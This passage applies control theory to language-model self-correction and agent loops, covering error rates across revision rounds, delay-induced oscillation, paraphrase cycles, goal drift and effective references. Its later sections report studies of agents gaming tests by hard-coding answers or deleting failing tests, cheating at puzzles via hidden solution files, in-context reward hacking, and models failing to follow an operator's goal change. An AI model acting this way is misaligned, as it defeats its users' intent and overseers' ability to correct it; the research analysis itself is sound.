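*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the counterexamples. Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers once and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Four of the results appear below, with the limit calculated from those counts. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

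| Model and task | Start | EIR | ECR | After one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The two Llama models fix the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changes nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gains 25 points, because it has few right answers to lose. The larger one does this to about a twentieth of its right answers and ends with a lower score. All four models have an EIR far above 0.5%, yet three of them improve.

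Zhang's figures need some caution. He extrapolated the limits from a single round, the models did not all run under the same settings, and he could recheck the raw records for only two of his 82 combinations of model and task. He also left out commercial frontier models. But one sound case is enough to refute a general boundary, and the small Llama model's gain is far too large to be noise.

Prompts change both rates. Liu and Meng gave GPT-4o-mini a "verify-first" prompt, which tells the model to check its answer before revising it. Its EIR fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. If the 2% is a per-round rate, it can remove at most two points each round, so the loss must have built up over at least four rounds. Once the EIR is zero, accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds for any ECR above zero, but at an ECR of 0.2% a model would need about 350 rounds to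 halve its errors. Liu and Meng similarly conclude from the small gain that a prompt can stop the damage, but that real improvement needs a higher ECR, which probably takes training.

A cautious prompt can also reduce the gain to zero. In one run, Zhang instructed OLMo-3-7B to keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete error. The model got 533 of 1,319 problems right both before and after the revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With both rates at zero, α is 1 and the loop has no effect on accuracy, however many rounds it runs.

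In the control model, prompts that push for change increase the gain and lower the limit. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 LLMs with BoolQ, ranging from one that urged the LLM to stick to its answer to one that urged it to switch at any weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forceful requests to switch increased the number of right answers changed to wrong ones more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

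### A good fit with the wrong rates

*CyberCorrect*, the system in which one model is both plant and critic, provides another test of the equation. Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks they built themselves. Accuracy was 58.4% without correction, 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with a limit of two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.

The first two gains are 15.0 and 4.8 points, so α = 4.8/15.0 = 0.32 and the predicted limit is 80.5%. With these values, the equation predicts 79.7% after three rounds, almost exactly the measured figure, and 80.2% after four, which is slightly too high.

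The rates behind the curve fit much less well. An α of 0.32 and a limit of 80.5% imply an ECR of 0.55 and an EIR of 0.13. Over three rounds, those rates would fix 78% of the answers that were wrong at the start and break 19% of those that were right. Wu and colleagues report that their system fixed 68.7%, and given the final accuracy, it must have broken about 12%. It fixed and broke fewer answers than the equation implies, and these two errors nearly cancel in the accuracy curve, so measuring the rates requires following individual answers.

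Wu and colleagues' measures of instability do not supply them. The model that wrote the answer also gives it an error score, and they count an "overshoot" when a revision makes that score worse by more than 0.1. The system then returns to the earlier version. When they removed this rollback, overshoots rose from 8.2% of tasks to 15.6% and accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so the score partly reflects real damage. They also count an "oscillation" when an answer changes and then changes back. This happened in 3.6% of tasks, against 14.5% when a generic prompt told GPT-4 to reconsider. An oscillation does not show that α is negative, because an answer can turn from right to wrong and back by chance whenever both changes have positive rates, even while average accuracy moves smoothly towards its limit.

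### What an external check changes

A model that reviews its own work needs good judgement both to recognise an error and to repair it. A test suite takes over much of the work of detecting errors. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the early work, found no study in which feedback from a prompted model had led to successful self-correction on general tasks, but it found that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available.

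The equation shows why. If the scaffold runs the tests first and asks for a revision only when one fails, it leaves every passing program alone. As far as the tests can tell, EIR is zero, and the equation becomes

Acc(t) = 1 − (1 − ECR)ᵗ·(1 − Acc(0))

With a perfect check, the EIR falls to zero, and the model that started with 900 right answers has 941 after five rounds, compared with 869 at an EIR of 0.02. Its ECR is still 0.10, so it is no better at correcting errors. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect check by freezing each answer as soon as it was right, and the accuracy of Llama3-8B rose towards 100%. They concluded that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside information.

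In an older experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 problems from GSM8K, and it got 191 right. After one round of unaided self-correction, it had 183 right. In a second procedure on the same problems, an answer key was used to send back only the wrong answers for revision, and the model reached 195. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out what these totals imply for individual answers. The second procedure could not break any right answers, so it fixed exactly four of the nine wrong ones. Unaided self-correction must have broken at least eight right answers and at most 17. A round that fixes four answers raises the total only if it breaks three or fewer.

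Ordinary work doesn't come with answer keys, but it often comes with tests. Reitich also measured what happens when a model revises code without test results. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 small Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. He then had the model revise the passing programs without telling it that they had passed, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material that another model had written about the task, it broke 100. A scaffold that ran the tests before revision would not have requested these changes, and one that ran them afterwards could have restored the old versions.

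Tests can also raise ECR, because they may show the model where to look. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the advantage as more diagnostic feedback that is less tied to the original draft, though the system still has to locate the fault, choose between repairs and roll back bad ones. How much a check helps depends on the kind of error. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logic errors persisted. One likely reason is that a crash report identifies a line, whereas a failed test may show only that the output was wrong. In the same experiments, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept improving over the rounds, while the others levelled off early.

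An external check also makes a right answer permanent. An EIR of zero makes "right" an absorbing state, which is a state that a process never leaves. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, found that late checks can make a group of agents' opinions unstable, but that the effect disappears for factual questions with grounded answers, where truth is absorbing.

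Imperfect tests bring the limit back. Suppose 100 programs fail their tests, and each new attempt has a 10% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that the tests miss. The scaffold accepts both kinds, so all 100 programs eventually pass, but only 10/(10 + 2) of them, about 83, are right. An EIR of 0.02 produced the same limit earlier. Here the cause is errors that the tests miss rather than the model's bad revisions, and the loop gives no sign that the tests are faulty.

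### Whether the rates stay constant

The equation holds only if ECR and EIR stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found both nearly constant for Llama3-8B. They argue that the rates stay constant for a single question because the model sees only the question and its latest answer, so nothing in the input shows which round it is in. The rates for a whole dataset could still change, because questions differ.

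Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the 40 wrong answers, it can fix 20 with probability one half in each round, and it can never fix the other 20. It never changes a right answer to a wrong one. On average, round 1 fixes 10 of the 40 wrong answers (an ECR of 0.25), round 2 fixes 5 of the remaining 30 (0.17), and round 3 fixes 2.5 of the remaining 25 (0.10). The ECR falls because the questions the model can't fix make up a growing share of the wrong answers, even though its chance of fixing each of the others stays the same. Extrapolating from the round 1 rates would therefore predict a limit of 100% accuracy, but the actual limit is 80%.

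Program repair looks much like this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair their own programs using feedback. The models wrote several first versions for each task. A failing version was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the others had passed. If 36 is a ratio of probabilities, at most one in 36 failing versions recovered on tasks where every first version failed.

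The first attempt brought 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Constant rates fit that figure but not the programs that never recovered. A loop with a constant α = 0.47 would also cover 53% of the distance in its first round, but after ten rounds it would leave only about one two-thousandth of the distance. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the loop produced the same wrong program ten times in a row.

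Repetition of this kind also violates the assumption that errors are independent. With an ECR of 0.10 and independent rounds, a wrong answer has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds, and the tenth round has a 10% chance of correcting it even if the first nine failed. If the model repeats itself, nine failures are strong evidence that the tenth attempt will fail too. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a similar argument about a model's approval of its own answers. When the model's errors and its judgements of them come from a shared blind spot, its confidence after many rounds of self-critique reflects that blind spot, and further rounds are not independent checks.

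Yang and colleagues' models saw only their latest answer, but a coding agent can usually see its earlier attempts too. In the program-repair study, giving the models their full history did not raise the recovery rate. On one of the harder benchmarks, it lowered the rate by 7.5 points, and the share of failed programs that the models repeated unchanged rose from about 38% to about 49%.

Reitich tested whether knowing if the current answer is right or wrong is enough to predict whether the next one will be right. In his chain, Mistral solved a problem, solved it again with a worked solution from Llama 3.2 in its prompt, and passed its answer to Qwen 2.5, which checked it and could replace it. If only the current status matters, multiplying the transition probabilities of the two steps should give those of the whole chain. The products came close on average but missed by up to 13 percentage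 points for one group of problems. The transition rates also depended on the mix of tasks. Rates pooled over arithmetic problems of all depths predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of at most 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same, but 7.1 points when he shifted it to a single depth.

These results make the equation less reliable for forecasting many rounds, but the rule for a single round still holds. The next round raises accuracy exactly when it fixes more answers than it breaks, whatever the earlier rates were. A developer can estimate both numbers from a sample of recent tasks with known answers, and measure them again when the prompt, the tools or the kind of task changes.

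The rule also gives fixes and breakages equal weight. Zhang proposes a separate weight for the harm a breakage does. In the worked example with an EIR of 0.005, a round fixes 10 answers and breaks 4.5, so it stops being worthwhile once a breakage does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a fix does good. The weight could be far higher for an agent that might delete a folder in a bad revision.

A scaffold can also request revisions for only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, which he calls gates, to decide from the first answer alone whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. Zhang regards these results as exploratory because he could not confirm that every gate's test questions were excluded from its training data. A gate can also request too few revisions. On a test of causal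 reasoning, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

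## Stability, drift and oscillation over many steps

A developer can use the rule for a single round to judge whether the next revision is likely to help. But a coding agent may make several hundred tool calls, and over that many steps its work may settle, drift away from the request or oscillate. Control theory defines these outcomes exactly.

### Equilibrium, attractor and limit cycle

If xₜ is the state of a loop at step t, the loop's rule can be written as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). An equilibrium is a state x* that the rule leaves unchanged, so that f(x*) = x*. For the coding agent, a finished repair that further rounds don't alter is an equilibrium, and so is a broken program that the agent resubmits unchanged every time.

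An equilibrium x* is stable if runs that start near it stay near it. More exactly, for every distance ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that any run starting within δ of x* remains within ε of it at every later step. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if runs that start close enough also converge to x*. A ball on a level table is stable but not asymptotically stable, because if it is set down a centimetre to the left, it stays there. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable, and a ball balanced on top of a dome is unstable.

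An attractor is a state or set of states towards which nearby trajectories move. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A limit cycle is a repeating sequence of states, and it is an attractor if nearby trajectories approach it. A thermostat that turns the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C brings the room into such a cycle, whatever the starting temperature.

Language models sample their actions at random, so a real agent is rarely exactly at an equilibrium. *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) allows for this with the condition that the expected distance from the equilibrium after each step is at most ρ times the current distance, plus a noise term σ, with ρ below 1. The expected distance then eventually falls to about σ/(1 − ρ) or less, which is 2 units when ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1. When a model repeatedly refined an abstract, the changes shrank at a rate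 that implies a ρ of about 0.4. Wu, Yu and Yin point out that a single run can't establish the condition. A direct test would start from several different drafts and measure whether they grow more alike.

Drift occurs when a steady push moves a loop and nothing corrects it, whereas an unstable loop enlarges small differences. Suppose that a coding agent adds one needless setting to a configuration file at every step and nothing removes them. A run that starts with no needless settings goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and a run that starts with one goes 1, 2, 3, 4, so the gap between them stays at 1. In an unstable loop that multiplies the deviation by 1.5 each round, runs that start with deviations of 4 and 5 are more than 5 apart after four rounds. Fixing drift requires adding the missing correction, but an unstable loop may already be correcting too hard.

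A loop can also be stable around the wrong state, in which case it moves steadily away from what the user asked for. Agent researchers call any growing departure from the assigned goal "goal drift", whatever its cause.

Asymptotic stability concerns what happens eventually, but an agent runs for a limited number of steps. If each step halves an error, an error of 8 units shrinks to less than 0.01 in ten steps, but only to 4 if one step is left. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, found something similar within single answers by small models, where abrupt changes in the next-token probabilities were more often associated with wrong answers when they came late than when they came early. They call these changes "instability", but an abrupt change doesn't show that a model amplifies small deviations. Their result is better evidence about how much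 time a model needs to recover than about instability in that sense.

### How delay turns correction into oscillation

In the heated room, each round of correction responded to the current temperature. Now let the correction respond to a measurement that is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

As before, x is the deviation and k is the loop gain per round. With d = 0, this is the earlier heated-room example, which is stable for any k between 0 and 2.

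For d = 1, look for a solution in which every step multiplies the deviation by the same number λ, so that x(t) = λᵗ. Substituting this and dividing by λᵗ⁻¹ gives

λ² − λ + k = 0

If k is between 0 and 1/4, the deviation dies out without swinging. If k is above 1/4, the two roots of this equation are a complex pair, so the deviation swings around zero. The product of the roots is k, so each has size √k, and the swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The one-step delay has halved the gain above which the loop becomes unstable.

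The same substitution works for any delay and gives λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + k = 0. The loop is asymptotically stable if every root has size below 1. This holds when k is just above zero, so the limit is the smallest k at which some root reaches size 1. Such a root has the form λ = e^(iω), where ω is the angle by which the swing advances per step, and the equation becomes

e^(idω)·(1 − e^(iω)) = k

The left side has size 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal k. Its angle is dω + ω/2 − π/2, which must be zero because k is a positive real number. The smallest ω that satisfies this is π/(2d + 1). The loop is therefore stable exactly when

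0 < k < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the same limit, written as 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)), and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. He also proves that raising k further never brings a root back inside the unit circle, which the sketch above assumes.

| Delay d | Largest stable k | Length of one full swing at that k |
|---|---|---|
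| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 steps |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 steps |

Bechhoefer explains that delay has this effect because a pure delay shifts the timing of every signal without changing its strength. The shift is a larger fraction of a cycle for fast signals than for slow ones. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the deviation, so feedback meant to be negative acts as positive feedback.

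### A coding agent with stale test results

Suppose the coding agent is tuning a timeout, the time a program waits for a reply before it gives up. The best value is 10 seconds and the current one is 14. A load test measures the timeout's error in seconds, but the test is slow, so each report describes the program as it was two edits earlier. With each edit, the agent corrects the full reported error. So d = 2 and k = 1, and k is above the limit of 0.618.

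| Round | Deviation in the report | New timeout | True deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 14 s | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 s | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 s | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 s | −8 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 s | −8 |
| 5 | −4 | 6 s | −4 |
| 6 | −8 | 14 s | 4 |
| 7 | −8 | 22 s | 12 |
| 8 | −4 | 26 s | 16 |

The agent reaches the right value in round 1 and then corrects the same error twice more, because the next two reports still describe the original program. Each edit is reasonable given the latest report, but by round 11 the equation gives a timeout of minus 6 seconds. Without the delay, the same gain would have corrected the error in one round.

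Late human review can do the same. If a reviewer asks for more logging after reading a draft from two edits ago, an agent that has already added some will add more, and the reviewer will later ask for less.

Several changes would reduce the oscillation. With k = 0.25, the deviation falls from 4 to 0.25 in four rounds and then stays within about 0.56 of zero. The agent could also make one edit and wait for a report that covers it, which is slower but removes the delay from each decision. Unlike a thermostat, a language model could also work out that the report predates its recent edits, because its context usually lists them. Whether it does so would need testing, and the feedback blindness described earlier is a reason for doubt.

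The delay in this equation should be the full age of the information. If the equation applied to the test runner that crashed silently, using only the 3-step control lag would give a gain limit of 0.445, but the information was 10 steps old, so the limit would be 0.149.

The equation applies only if the deviation can be positive or negative, and the gain stays the same from round to round. A timeout meets the first condition because it can be too long or too short, but a count of failing tests doesn't because it can't fall below zero. Itkin's result on late checks in groups of agents suggests that delay can destabilise language models too, but the experiments below did not vary the delay.

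### Paraphrase and negation in a loop

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied the simplest kind of loop, in which a model rewrites a text, then rewrites its own output, and so on. To measure how the text's meaning changed, he used an embedding, a function that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. He adjusted the similarity scores between vectors to agree with human ratings of sentence pairs.

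His definitions use clusters, which are stretches of the run where, apart from brief interruptions, each text is similar to the one before and all lie close to a common centre, which he calls the attractor. A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates among a finite set of recurring clusters, and exploratory if it moves without a repeating pattern and never stabilises.

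Tacheny ran two prompts in loops of 50 steps each on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. The first prompt was to paraphrase the text so that it sounded slightly more natural but kept its meaning. Similarity between consecutive texts stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. The run formed two clusters (steps 0–18 and 21–50) at a medium setting for cluster size and one at a coarse setting. The second prompt was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Consecutive similarity mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed at any setting. Tacheny classed the paraphrase loop as contractive and the negation loop as exploratory, and reported no sustained oscillation.

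From step 20 to step 50 of the negation run, the texts alternate between two opposite claims. Reality is fluid, subjective or chaotic in every even-numbered text, and fixed, objective or ordered in every odd-numbered one. Tacheny's method misses this because a cluster requires each text to resemble the one immediately before, so the loop counts as exploratory. To detect the alternation, he would have had to compare each text with the one two steps earlier.

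Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, made that comparison for paraphrasing. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, rewrite sentences for 15 rounds, and measured the share of characters that separated one version from another. Each version resembled the one from two rounds before more than it resembled the last one. On their scale, where 1 means that every version exactly matches the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase compared with its source would score about 0.32. (A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove a cycle. The full grid of distances, which separates odd rounds from even ones, does that better.)

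The two studies of paraphrasing are compatible because one measured meaning and the other measured wording. Tacheny's contractive run even contains a short cycle of the kind that Wang, Li and colleagues describe. From step 3 to step 13, the meaning stayed the same, but the wording alternated between music "bridges cultural divides" at odd steps and "transcends cultural boundaries" at even steps.

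### What an embedding shows about behaviour

An embedding trajectory can show that a model's texts have stopped changing in meaning or have moved far from the starting point. A scaffold can use it to detect an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, provided it compares texts several steps apart.

The vector for an agent's message doesn't show what the agent did. Two commands may differ by one word and have nearly the same vector, although one deletes temporary files and the other deletes the user's work. The effect of a command also depends on the state of the disk, so the same command can do different things on different days. An agent whose messages have converged could still be adding a line to a log file at every step until the disk fills up.

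Tacheny acknowledges part of this when he writes that the embedding need not be the true state space of the process. He also limits his claims to 50 steps and one model. His loops had no tools and no plant, so even a perfect embedding would have recorded only text. An engineer whose agent acts on files needs to track the files as well.

### Loops that repeat or undo their work

A coding agent that extracts some lines into a new function in one round and moves them back in the next is in a two-step cycle. Few measurements of such cycles exist for tool-using agents, and the paraphrase experiments are the closest parallel. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same two-step cycle when they asked models to polish text, clarify it, or translate it back and forth. They attribute the cycle to invertibility, meaning that the output of such a task is also an acceptable input from which the model can recover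 the earlier text. Many small code changes are invertible in this sense.

Each rewrite responds to the latest text, so delay does not cause these cycles. The instruction contributes because it requires a change even when the text needs none, which leaves the loop with no error that could fall to zero. Missing memory also contributes, but adding it does not stop the cycling. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both that and the current text, the texts settled into a cycle of three. The version from three rounds back was the nearest of the model's likely outputs that the instruction still allowed.

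The cycle seems to arise mainly because models favour a few wordings. Over successive rounds, the models became more confident in their next version and their samples became less varied. The cycle persisted with higher randomness, changing prompts and even a rotation among four different models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms barely weakened the cycle, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered the figure to 0.62. An agent that could answer "no change needed" would at least have an equilibrium it could reach.

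Memory loss can't explain why models in the program-repair study repeated identical failed programs, because on one benchmark they repeated themselves more when they could see their full history. The answers that changed and then changed back in the *CyberCorrect* experiments seem more related to gain, because they became more common when a generic prompt pushed GPT-4 to reconsider.

### Goal drift over long contexts

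Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure how far agents depart from an assigned goal. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages from colleagues pushed for a competing one, such as lower emissions. Over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, all the agents tended to drift more under this pressure. The researchers found evidence that agents relied more on matching patterns in the context as it grew longer.

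Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5·(S − M)/T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that oppose it, and T is the total budget. If the agent invests everything, this is just M/T. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps. The newer models, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift.

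The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the portfolio for 30 steps and handed its whole context to a newer model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, mostly made the drift worse. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. These runs all continued from a single GPT-4o-mini run. A second simulation, of an emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

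The newer models pursued the goal stably from a clean start, but for several of them the basin of attraction was limited. Pattern-matching could produce this through positive feedback. Let m be the share of past actions in the context that served the wrong goal, and suppose that the chance of another such action rises with m. For example, the chance might be below m when m is under 0.4, and above m when m is between 0.4 and 0.9. The loop would then have two attractors. A run that inherits a context with m below 0.4 would return to the goal, while one that inherits a higher m would move towards 0.9.

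Menon and colleagues did not fit a two-attractor model, but one of their other tests gives it some support. They had each LLM pursue profit for 15 steps, changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions, and observed ten more steps. The LLMs nearly always followed one goal or the other completely. Two attractors would produce this pattern, but so would an LLM that overlooked the new prompt. Handing over the context after 5, 10, 15 and 20 drifting steps would be a better test, because a two-attractor model predicts a threshold in the number of steps.

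Positive feedback from the record of past actions seems the most likely cause of the drift, with a strength that depends on the model. Memory loss is an unlikely cause, since the current goal was in the system prompt throughout. Delay seems unlikely too, because the simulation supplied accurate stock data. Drift also doesn't seem to come from giving the system prompt too little priority, because obedience to it in a direct test was a poor guide to drift. In that test, the researchers followed the system prompt with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. The two GPT-5 models obeyed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient, yet it was one of the models that inherited drift most readily.

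Part of the measured drift also comes from the plant, here the portfolio. In a version where GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal and ten more after it expired, most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old ones. If a portfolio starts with 100 units in the wrong stocks and the agent invests 10 new units correctly each quarter, the drift score after ten quarters is still 100/200 = 0.5. Some apparent drift was also a reasonable reading of an unclear reference (the goal as worded in the prompt), since GPT-5-mini recovered fully after the ordinary handover only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

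### Conversations between copies of a model

Two instances of one model can form a loop by answering each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that open-ended conversations between instances tended to settle into a fixed theme, moving from philosophical discussion towards gratitude and spiritual language. Anthropic called this an "attractor".

Each instance replies to the latest message and can read the earlier ones, so neither delay nor memory loss is a likely cause. The conversation has no task or outside measurement, so nothing corrects a gradual change of subject. If each reply is slightly warmer than the message before it, the warmth will build up until it reaches the limit of the model's range of expression. That would be positive feedback, but it needs a starting direction, which presumably comes from tendencies that both instances share.

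An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by pairing the model with a different one or by inserting a neutral message halfway through. If the theme returns after the interruption, it is an attractor in the strict sense, not just a topic the two instances happened to reach. Changing the partner might not remove the theme, since the paraphrase cycles persisted through a rotation among four models.

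### Why a stable loop need not be safe

Stability describes what happens to deviations from an equilibrium, and a stable equilibrium can still be a bad one. Wu, Yu and Yin had a model revise its own repairs of two real software bugs for ten rounds, without access to a set of hidden tests. The repair for a bug in how a library displays file sizes settled at a version that passed 14.3% of the hidden tests, and the repair for a bug in matching file names settled at one that passed 40%. Further revision changed neither score. General advice changed the code for the first bug considerably but did not raise its score.

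More specific feedback could change the outcome. Reports of the actual errors raised the first score to 46.9%. On the second bug, these reports sometimes led to a complete repair and sometimes made the program worse, but a description of the root cause led to a complete repair in all five runs. The researchers chose these two bugs partly because the feedback had an informative effect on them, so the results show that code repair can get stuck at a wrong answer, but not how often it does.

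A loop that converges to the right state can still do damage on the way. In the timeout example, suppose the delay is one step and the gain is 0.9, which is inside the stable range. Starting from 14 seconds, the timeout goes to 10.4, 6.8, 6.4 and 9.3, and eventually settles at 10. If some replies take 8 seconds, the program drops them in the second and third rounds. A dropped reply may be easy to repeat, but if an agent deletes a folder during an overshoot, the folder isn't restored when the loop settles. Asymptotic stability is therefore not enough to guarantee safety, which requires every state along the way to be safe.

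Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift may also be harder for operators to correct. In the test where the operator replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch.

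## What the loop regulates, and its side effects

A stable loop can settle in a state that nobody asked for. The room with the faulty thermometer, for example, settled near 18 °C although its reference was 20 °C. A developer therefore needs to know which state a loop's feedback leads to, and cannot rely on the instruction in the prompt to predict it.

### The effective reference

A loop's effective reference is the quantity that its feedback in fact drives, along with the values at which correction stops. Let m(s) be the reading that comes back when the plant is in state s, and let M* be the set of readings that lead to no further correction. The loop can then come to rest anywhere in

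S* = {s : m(s) is in M*}

For the coding agent, m(s) is the test report and M* contains a single reading, "0 failed". S* therefore includes a proper repair, which is the only result the user wanted, but also a program that stores the forty expected answers and a project whose failing test the agent has deleted.

Side effects come from whatever the measurement m leaves out. Suppose a repair makes all the tests pass but also makes the program ten times slower. If no test measures speed, the test report is the same as for a fast repair, so the loop doesn't correct the slowdown. The feedback makes slow programs neither more nor less likely, so how often they occur depends on the model and the task.

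An experimenter can find the effective reference by making the instruction and the feedback disagree. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding wrong test cases to programming problems. In one example, the model's first program passes all 16 hidden tests, which are correct. Two of the four public tests are wrong, and the model receives one of these as feedback. It changes the program, which then passes the wrong test and fails most of the hidden ones. This failure involved no tampering, because the models, unlike the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, could not change the tests.

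A model that does this may give the test more weight than its own reading of the problem, as a human programmer might. But Chen and colleagues also saw models store the wrong answer for a particular input, which is harder to explain as a revised reading of the problem because the general method stays the same. They found such behaviour in both open-weight and commercial models. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it, so the effective reference depends on the policy as well as the sensor.

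### Thermostats and utility functions

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number and so ranks any two of them. A utility maximiser takes the available action with the highest expected utility. A thermostat only holds one variable near one value. It does not rank a warm house with a large fuel bill against a cool house with a small one.

One can describe any behaviour as maximising some function if one can choose the function freely, and the thermostat's can be written as maximising −(y − 20)². It is more useful to compare the thermostat with a maximiser, meaning an agent that has a fixed ranking of outcomes and searches all its actions for the best. If such an agent ranked outcomes by the thermometer's reading and could reach the thermometer, it might warm the bulb with a match. The thermostat won't, because its only action is to switch the furnace. A coding agent is closer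 to the maximiser in this respect, because its shell lets it take many different actions.

A scaffolded agent may also regulate several variables at once with no common objective. One loop may reduce the number of failing tests while another compacts the context to keep it below a token limit. If compaction drops the user's request to leave a certain folder alone, the second loop still meets its target, because no part of the system weighs the tokens saved against the instruction lost. Two loops can also undo each other's work. If one rule makes the agent add logging whenever an error is hard to trace, and another makes it cut any file longer than 300 lines, the same lines may be added and removed repeatedly. A maximiser with a fixed ranking of the file's possible versions, and some penalty for each edit, would stop.

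The two views also differ on when an agent stops. A thermostat does nothing more once the reading is right. A maximiser that estimates a 99% chance of passing a test has a reason to take another step if that raises the chance to 99.9%, unless the step's downsides outweigh the gain.

They differ again on what makes an agent cheat. Let V be the value of winning, h the chance of winning honestly, q the chance of winning by cheating, and C whatever cost the agent attaches to cheating. A maximiser cheats when

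V·(q − h) > C

With V = 10, q = 1, h = 0.9 and C = 2, the left side is 1 and the agent doesn't cheat. A harder task with h = 0.5 raises the left side to 5, and the agent cheats. It also cheats if h stays at 0.9 but the stakes rise to V = 30, which makes the left side 3. If the agent instead cheats because an error persists after honest attempts, difficulty should affect whether it cheats, but stakes may not.

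*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied both difficulty and stakes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played Wordle and two other puzzles with access to a mock file system. It contained the solution in a hidden file and source code with an exploitable bug, and the software recorded every use of either. For most models and puzzles, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. To vary the stakes, the experiment used prompts that told the model only to win, promised reward and punishment, or said it would be replaced if it failed. Stakes had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when they were higher.

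This result supports the feedback view only weakly, because a model may not treat a threat in a prompt as a real stake, and the threat may also suggest that somebody is watching.

The feedback view predicts much less about how an agent will reduce an error. The test report alone doesn't show whether the agent will next make a repair or return a stored answer. The feedback view also explains little about planning. A thermostat doesn't store fuel for later, but many different goals give a maximiser reason to collect money, access or information for later use.

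### Reward hacking inside a context window

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. It is best known from training, where a program adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, also describes in-context reward hacking, which occurs during use, when the weights are fixed and the model adapts through its context. The survey cites 2024 work by Pan, McKee-Reid and their colleagues.

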